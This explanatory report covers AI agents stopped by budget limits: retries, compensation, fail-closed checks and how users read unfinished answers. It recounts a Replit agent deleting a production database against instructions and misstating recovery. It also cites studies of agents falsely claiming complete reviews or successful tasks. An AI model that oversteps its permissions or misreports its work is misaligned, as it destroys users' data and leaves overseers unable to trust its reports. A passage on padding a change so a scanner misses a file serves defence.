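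Across all 12 test tasks, when the change went through but the confirmation was lost, blind retries recovered only 21% of the time and caused duplicate actions in 58% of runs. Adding keys to the requests raised recovery only to 33%, because just three of the twelve services recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made all twelve services recognise keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. An operator therefore has to find out whether each service recognises the keys.

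These agents still had budget to retry or investigate, but an agent at its limit leaves that work to the next run. The study used only a few simulated tasks, and the researchers added the "check first" method after the main study.

Checking first can also fail, as Li shows with two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the request for refund 121 got lost. In the other, the payment company is still processing it and will pay in 90 seconds. If the next run checks after ten seconds, it finds no payment in either case. A policy that always retries in the first situation will therefore also retry in the second and pay twice. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this without a known limit on how long a request may take.

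When an action had already taken effect, the six strongest models tested repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. They repeated it in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress.

Waiting longer before checking helps, but it's slow. When delays ran up to two hours, a policy based on a one-hour maximum achieved the right result in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per run. With keys on every service and software that attached them automatically, 94% of runs achieved the right result, and each took 1.5 minutes. In these tests, agents that reused the original key never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

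In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so a handoff note can't rely on the agent's account of what it did. The software has to record each request before sending it and mark it "unknown" until a confirmation arrives. The note for the refund run would then list 120 customers as paid, one as unknown and 79 as not started.

### Starting only what the budget can finish

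tianpan.co's rule for such actions is that a write (an action that changes something) should not start unless the remaining budget covers its completion. Suppose a refund takes three calls: one to look up the order, one to send the money and one to confirm the payment. With 200 calls, the agent can complete 66 refunds and should leave the last two calls unused. If it started a 67th, it would send the money but have no call left to confirm it.

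To apply the rule, someone has to decide which actions belong together. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as the smallest group of actions that must succeed or fail together. Each refund is its own unit, because paying one customer doesn't depend on paying the next. Switching suppliers is one unit with two actions, cancelling the old contract and placing the new order, so the agent needs enough budget for both before it starts either.

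The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows how much of the budget an action will need. Ordering from a new supplier might take four calls, or it might never finish because the site keeps returning a login page. Ethereum has the same problem because, as ethos.dev points out, there is no general way to find out how much computation a program needs without running it. Ethereum can start the program anyway because it can always revert the changes.

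An agent can sometimes do something similar when it doesn't know how much of its budget an action will use but does know how much undoing it will use. It can start the action and reserve enough budget to undo it. Suppose it has 30 calls left and withdrawing an unconfirmed order takes two. It can use up to 28 calls trying to place the new order while the old contract stays in force. If the supplier confirms, the agent cancels the old contract in one call. If not, it withdraws the order. The factory has a supplier either way, as long as the withdrawal and the cancellation are as reliable as the agent assumes.

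When an action can't be undone, the operator can use past runs to estimate how much budget it needs. tianpan.co suggests basing time limits on the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of past runs finished. If the agent applies the same standard to a write and starts it with only that much budget left, the limit will still interrupt it about one time in a hundred. That may be acceptable for a ticket that someone can correct later. For a large bank transfer, the agent should make the transfer last, after all the uncertain work, or ask a person.

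The agent's own forecast is a poor basis for this decision. Lin and colleagues found in BAGEN that agents' forecasts tend to be optimistic, so an agent that relied on its own would start too many writes.

### Agents that can undo their work

SagaLLM builds compensation into the agent's software. In its main example, the agent books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel has no rooms, the software cancels the train, the first hotel and the outbound flight, in that order. It keeps the booking numbers and cancellation terms in a log outside the model, so the cancellations don't depend on the model's memory.

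Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, such as rescheduling a family dinner after a flight delay. These tests are weak evidence that it can reverse real payments, because changing a plan costs nothing. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for prompting a model to find the compensating action and its inputs. If the model picks the wrong booking number, it makes a second mistake while trying to undo the first.

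*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Before a repair, the software records the state of the system. It then allows at most 20 commands and compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. If a repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, for example, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last, until the severity is back at 15.

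STRATUS accepts only commands it can reverse. It refuses destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. With GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems. A version that could retry but not undo solved 3, and a version that made only one attempt solved 2. The sample is small and the model is old, but the difference is large and has a plausible explanation. Without undo, each new attempt starts with any damage from the last one still in place.

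Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately but holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole group of actions is ready. Meanwhile, the agent receives a reply that the email is queued. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 runs in which a timeout, a failed tool or one of three other causes meant that no email should be sent.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, of 500 |
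| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact (saga) | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Atomix, with the correct label | 0 |

The saga did badly because an email can't be unsent. Two older methods also sent no emails by mistake, but they required more code for each tool. The wrongly labelled case shows how much the results depend on the person who classifies the tools.

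Holding actions back doesn't make them atomic. If Atomix held all 200 refunds, it would still have to release them one after another, and a failure at the payment company could leave 120 paid and 80 unpaid. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that software above the tools can't prevent this unless the services offer a way to commit together. Holding actions back still helps with a budget stop, because an ordinary program can release the refunds without further model calls, so the agent can't run out of tokens halfway through.

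Other designs from 2026 treat the whole task as a single unit. *Cordon* (2026) holds back all external effects until the task passes validation. If the task fails, it blocks those effects, reverses the local changes and keeps an audit record. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a run that commits if it meets its conditions and otherwise has its effects rolled back or compensated. This approach suits a change of suppliers, because a half-finished change is worse than none. It suits the refunds less well, because the first customers would have to wait for their money until the agent had dealt with all 200.

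### One call is enough

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. According to Lemkin's public account, he had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent also reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he later did.

A budget limit would not have prevented this deletion. An agent with a limit of 20 steps can delete a database on its first step. The command is only a few words long, and generating it costs about as much as generating a harmless query. The rule about completing writes would not have helped either, because the agent had enough budget to finish the deletion.

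If an agent may take n actions and none of them can do more than d dollars of damage, the total damage is at most

n · d.

A step limit bounds n but not d. With a limit of 200 refunds and a cap of $50 on each, the agent can pay out at most $10,000. Without the cap, a misplaced decimal point in a single refund could cost more than that. The payment software has to enforce the cap, because an instruction to the model can fail, as Lemkin's did.

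Access rights can protect a database in the same way. If the agent works on a copy and has no password for the original, the only loss from a deletion is the time needed to make a new copy. STRATUS's rule against commands without an undo would also have blocked the deletion or turned it into a move to a backup, if the software had recognised the command as destructive. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether someone can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. All of these controls apply from the agent's first action, whereas a budget limit stops the agent only once it has used up its budget.

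## How users and other programs read an unfinished answer

The harm a partial result can do depends on how the person or program receiving it interprets it. A person may rely on an incomplete answer as if it were complete, or may lose trust in a tool that keeps stopping early and give up on it, even though its partial results were useful.

The ideal experiment would give people real answers from agents stopped at a budget limit, some with a notice and some without, and record what they did next. None of the studies below did that. The closest ones tested answers that began with an expression of doubt, asked users to rate descriptions of agents' failures, or showed analysts a result while the computation was still running.

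### Relying too much on an answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a caveat, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

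| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer | Wish to use the system, 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI, no caveats | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person caveats | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal caveats | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

The differences between first-person caveats and no caveats are all statistically significant. Those between impersonal caveats and no caveats are not.

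People who saw no caveats often followed the AI even when it was wrong. They answered correctly 33.0% of the time on the four questions the AI got wrong, compared with 64.7% for people without AI help. First-person caveats closed part of this gap. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group were right 52.0% of the time if the answer had a caveat and 43.6% if it didn't. When the AI was right, a caveat lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. These breakdowns come from an exploratory analysis and are less certain than the figures in the table.

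Kim and colleagues attached the caveats at random, so a caveat didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The caveats seem to have worked by making people more careful. Participants reported doing their own internet search on 34.1% of the questions with a first-person caveat and 23.0% of those without. A notice that a run stopped early contains information about the answer, so it could help more.

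Readers are also poor at spotting a weak answer from its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

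In one study, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that has checked only seven of ten prices can write as long and fluent a justification as one that has checked all ten, so a buyer probably couldn't tell a forced answer from a finished one by reading it. The study used old models, but their age matters less because the finding is about how people read explanations.

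### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Readers who can't detect a gap themselves depend on the agent to disclose it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, do so. The prompts asked the agents to review every file in a collection and report how they had scoped the review. Tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a go/no-go check before a payments service was released. Smyth and colleagues then compared each report with the record of the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line found in no other file.

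Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files they gave an agent to review. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
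| Left files out and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects. Admitting the gap lets readers know that the review can't rule out a defect, but it doesn't improve the review itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others, so they almost always miss a defect in a file they haven't read.

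The agents in these runs ended their reviews on their own, not because of a budget limit, and the files fit in every model's context window. An agent that has just received a message about its limit might be more candid. Smyth and colleagues also designed the five tasks to be demanding and to test thoroughness, so the 67.9% isn't a rate for everyday work.

False reports of completion turn up in other kinds of work too, at very different rates:

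- In tasks with personal apps, such as those for email and payments, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents had claimed success in 75.8% of failures, counting only agent designs that explicitly signal completion.
- In robot manipulation, *CodeActionBench* (2026) found false claims of success in 15.0% of failed attempts with OpenAI's Astra, and in 34.2% and 26.8% with two set-ups of Claude Opus. The first figure is 3 of 20 attempts.
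- In reports by coding agents, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 false claims as overstating success, of which 110 overstated how complete the work was. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the requested pull request used.

After a budget stop, the software's stop reason would contradict a false "done", but a buyer who sees only the agent's text wouldn't know.

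### Giving up on a tool that stops short

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure. Each participant read short scenarios for five kinds and rated the seriousness of each from 1 to 5. Stopping before the task was done scored 2.35, significantly less serious than the other kinds. Participants rated an agent's misreporting of its own actions as both serious and hard to notice. The harder a failure was to notice, the more serious people tended to consider it (a rank correlation of −0.61). This suggests that users mind an agent openly stopping early much less than one falsely reporting that it finished.

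The study is weaker evidence on whether people eventually abandon a tool. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and one scenario can't reproduce the effect of a tenth early stop in a month. The participants also rated their own use of agents at 4.73 out of 5 on average, so they probably didn't include people who had already given up on agents. The same problem affects the finding that people who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than people who had only imagined it.

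Mittal and colleagues also classified complaints in 163,487 Reddit posts. They found 1,017 complaints about agents that kept running without making progress and 301 about agents that stopped too early. However, the number of complaints about a failure didn't correlate with how many survey participants had experienced it.

First-time users may be even more forgiving. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), they stayed charitable towards agents that had failed at their tasks, though perhaps partly because agents were new to them.

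The clearest sign that honesty can put users off comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that first-person caveats improved people's accuracy but reduced their wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers". Impersonal caveats didn't have this effect. People more often attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations when they saw first-person caveats (20.7%) than when they saw impersonal ones (7.4%). A notice such as "stopped at the 15-step limit" names an outside cause, so it may harm the tool's reputation less than "I'm not sure". That is a guess, since Kim and colleagues didn't test such notices.

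Users who rely too much on an agent can also end up abandoning it. Mittal and colleagues found that users often respond to misreported work by checking the agent's output by hand. One Reddit user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone. A buyer who catches one false claim of "cheapest of all ten" may recheck every later comparison, and then the agent no longer saves any time.

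### One answer in three wordings

Suppose the supplier agent has stopped with seven prices. The software could deliver the same finding in three ways.

| Wording | What the buyer reads |
| --- | --- |
| No notice | Supplier D is the cheapest, at $4.10 a bracket. |
| Vague caveat | I'm not completely sure, but Supplier D may be the cheapest, at $4.10 a bracket. |
| Exact coverage | 7 of 10 suppliers checked. Supplier D is the cheapest of these, at $4.10 a bracket. Not checked: supplier 8 (needs a login), suppliers 9 and 10 (budget limit reached). |

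Without a notice that the answer is unfinished, most buyers will probably order from Supplier D, since participants in Kim and colleagues' study mostly followed answers that had no caveats, whether right or wrong. If the agent opened the pages in random order, there is a 30% chance that a cheaper supplier is among the three it missed, and nothing in the sentence would prompt the buyer to look.

The vague caveat may prompt some buyers to check, but the strength of its effect is hard to control. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a model's opening words affected how often people relied on its answer. They relied on "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, "I would answer it's" 68%, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4%. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per wording, so small differences mean little. The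 large differences suggest that a strongly worded caveat could lead buyers to throw away seven correct prices. Kim and colleagues found a much milder effect, but their participants had to answer every question, and many would have given the AI's answer anyway.

A vague caveat also forces a buyer who takes it seriously to reopen all ten pages. If the answer lists exactly which pages the agent checked, the buyer only has to open the other three. The buyer may also know something the agent doesn't, for instance that supplier 9 only sells in bulk, and can then skip that page.

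None of these studies tested a coverage notice, so the case for it is an inference. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that expressed doubt only when the model's internal confidence was low. People got better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the expertise to find a better answer once they doubted the model's. Buyers don't need expertise to open three pages listed as unopened, so they should find a coverage notice easier to act on. A company could test this by showing each wording to a third of its users and recording how many open the missing pages before they order.

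The notice should be short and come first, because a long explanation may raise the buyer's confidence before the buyer learns of the gap. The software should also produce the coverage numbers, rather than the agent. When Smyth and colleagues asked agents to describe their coverage, most of those with a gap didn't disclose it. Their method, which looks for text from each file in the tool results, would work for price pages too, but it can count a file that the agent only partly read. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so a count of opened pages can overstate how much the agent read.

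Research on data analysis offers some evidence that people can work with partial results. In progressive systems, a chart appears early and improves while the computer processes the rest of the data. *ParcoursVis* (2025) describes such a system for health records and distinguishes an early stage in which results are noisy and untrustworthy, a mature stage in which they are stabilising, and a final stage. Analysts have to judge which stage a chart has reached before they trust it. According to *Progressive Data Science* (2018), an earlier study confirmed that analysts using a progressive system understood when to decide and when to wait.

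These analysts could watch the chart settle and wait for the final version, but the buyer gets a single snapshot and nothing more unless someone starts another run. An agent product could narrow this difference by showing the price table while the agent fills it in. *Progressive Data Science* cites a second study in which delays of more than ten seconds hurt people's attention, while partial results every one to five seconds kept attention at about the same level as instant results. A buyer who has watched seven rows appear would also be less likely to assume that all ten are there.

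### A scan that stops after 40 of 100 files

A program reads only the fields its developer told it to read. Suppose a company has an agent scan every proposed change to its code for security problems, and a second program merges the change if the scan finds none. One change involves 100 files. The agent reaches its budget limit after 40 and returns this:

`{"issues": []}`

The second program finds an empty list and merges the change, including 60 files that nobody has examined.

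The same kind of stop does less damage in a search, because a finding such as "Supplier D charges $4.10" stays true whatever the unopened pages contain. In a code scan, "No issues found" is a claim about all 100 files, and a single unread file can make it false. A partial scan can still show that a change is bad if it finds a problem, but only a full scan can support the conclusion that the change is good.

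It still provides some evidence. Suppose there is a probability p that the change contains one defect, equally likely to be in any file. The scan covers a fraction c of the files and detects a defect in a file it has read with probability d. After a scan that finds nothing, the probability that the change contains the defect is

p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd).

If p is 20% and d is 83.2%, the value from Smyth and colleagues' test, a clean scan of all 100 files lowers the probability of a defect from 20% to 4.0%. A clean scan of 40 files lowers it only to 14.3%.

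Engineers call a check fail-open if it lets things through when it can't finish, and fail-closed if it blocks them. The two designs behave the same when the check does finish. Electric locks come in both kinds. The lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, because people may need to get out, while the lock on a vault should stay shut.

| Result of the scan | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
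| 100 files read, no issue | Merge | Merge |
| 40 files read, one issue | Block | Block |
| 40 files read, no issue | Merge | Block |

A search should normally deliver what it has, with its coverage, because withholding seven correct prices protects nobody. A security check should normally fail closed, because its purpose is to stop what it can't clear. For that, the merging program needs more than a list of issues:

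`{"status": "incomplete", "files_read": 40, "files_total": 100, "issues": []}`

The program should merge only if the status is "complete" and the list is empty. If the status is missing, for example because the scanner crashed, the program should treat the scan as incomplete. An independent completion check can serve the same purpose if it catches missing work.

The scan report would still need these fields if a language model read it in place of the merging program. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that models acting as judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, whether or not the actions had succeeded. In the tasks with personal apps, where agents wrote no closing message, the judges took longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. The best judge scored 0.54 at telling finished from unfinished tasks, barely above the 0.5 expected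 from guessing.

Adding more agents doesn't solve this either. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the agents covered more files. But they still didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model.

### Who chooses the unread files

The calculation assumed that the defect was equally likely to be in any file. That assumption fails if the submitter wants to hide something, because the submitter controls how long the files are and often the order in which the scanner reads them. If the scan always stops at the same number of tokens and then passes the change, the submitter can make the harmful file come after that point. The probability of a defect then stays at 20% even after a clean result.

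Web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites, have long had the same weakness. Many inspect a request only up to a set size and let the operator decide what happens to longer ones. If the operator lets longer requests through, anyone who knows the limit can put content past it, where the firewall won't inspect it.

Scanning files in random order makes it harder for a submitter to predict which ones will be missed, but the submitter can still increase the share that is missed. Adding 300 harmless files to a 100-file change reduces the coverage of a 40-file scan from 40% to 10%. A fail-closed check, which blocks any change that hasn't been fully scanned, removes the incentive to add files because they would block the submitter's own change.

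### What it costs to refuse

Refusing incomplete scans also delays sound changes. Suppose 1% of changes contain a serious defect. After a clean scan of 40 of 100 files, the probability of a serious defect falls to about 0.67%, so roughly 149 of every 150 blocked changes are harmless. If each review takes $50 of someone's time and would find any defect, blocking saves money only when a defect would cost more than about $7,500. A defect in a payment system would easily cost more than that, but one in an internal page showing the canteen menu would not, so a fail-open check with a visible warning may be the better choice for that page.

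Developers whose changes are often blocked may also weaken the limit by raising the budget, exempting a folder from the scan or switching the limit off. The company then loses its protection against runaway loops as well. Albergotti's automatic top-ups show how easily someone can remove a limit.

If outsiders can lengthen someone else's input, such as a shared queue of support tickets, they can make a fail-closed check run out of budget and block everyone's work. To prevent this, the software needs a separate size limit for each sender, so that one person's long message uses up only that person's share.

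The company can avoid many refusals by dividing the work before the scan starts, since the file lengths are known in advance. Suppose all the files are equally long and the agent rereads its history at every step. A budget that covers 40 files in one run then allows 40 · 41 / 2 = 820 file readings. Scanning 100 files in one run would take 5,050. Three runs of 34, 33 and 33 files would take 595, 561 and 561 readings, so each fits within the limit, and together they use about a third as many readings as the single run. The program merges the change only if all three runs finish and find nothing.

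Separate runs can miss defects that are visible only by comparing two files, the kind Smyth and colleagues planted. The software should therefore keep files that depend on each other in the same run, even if the runs then differ in size.
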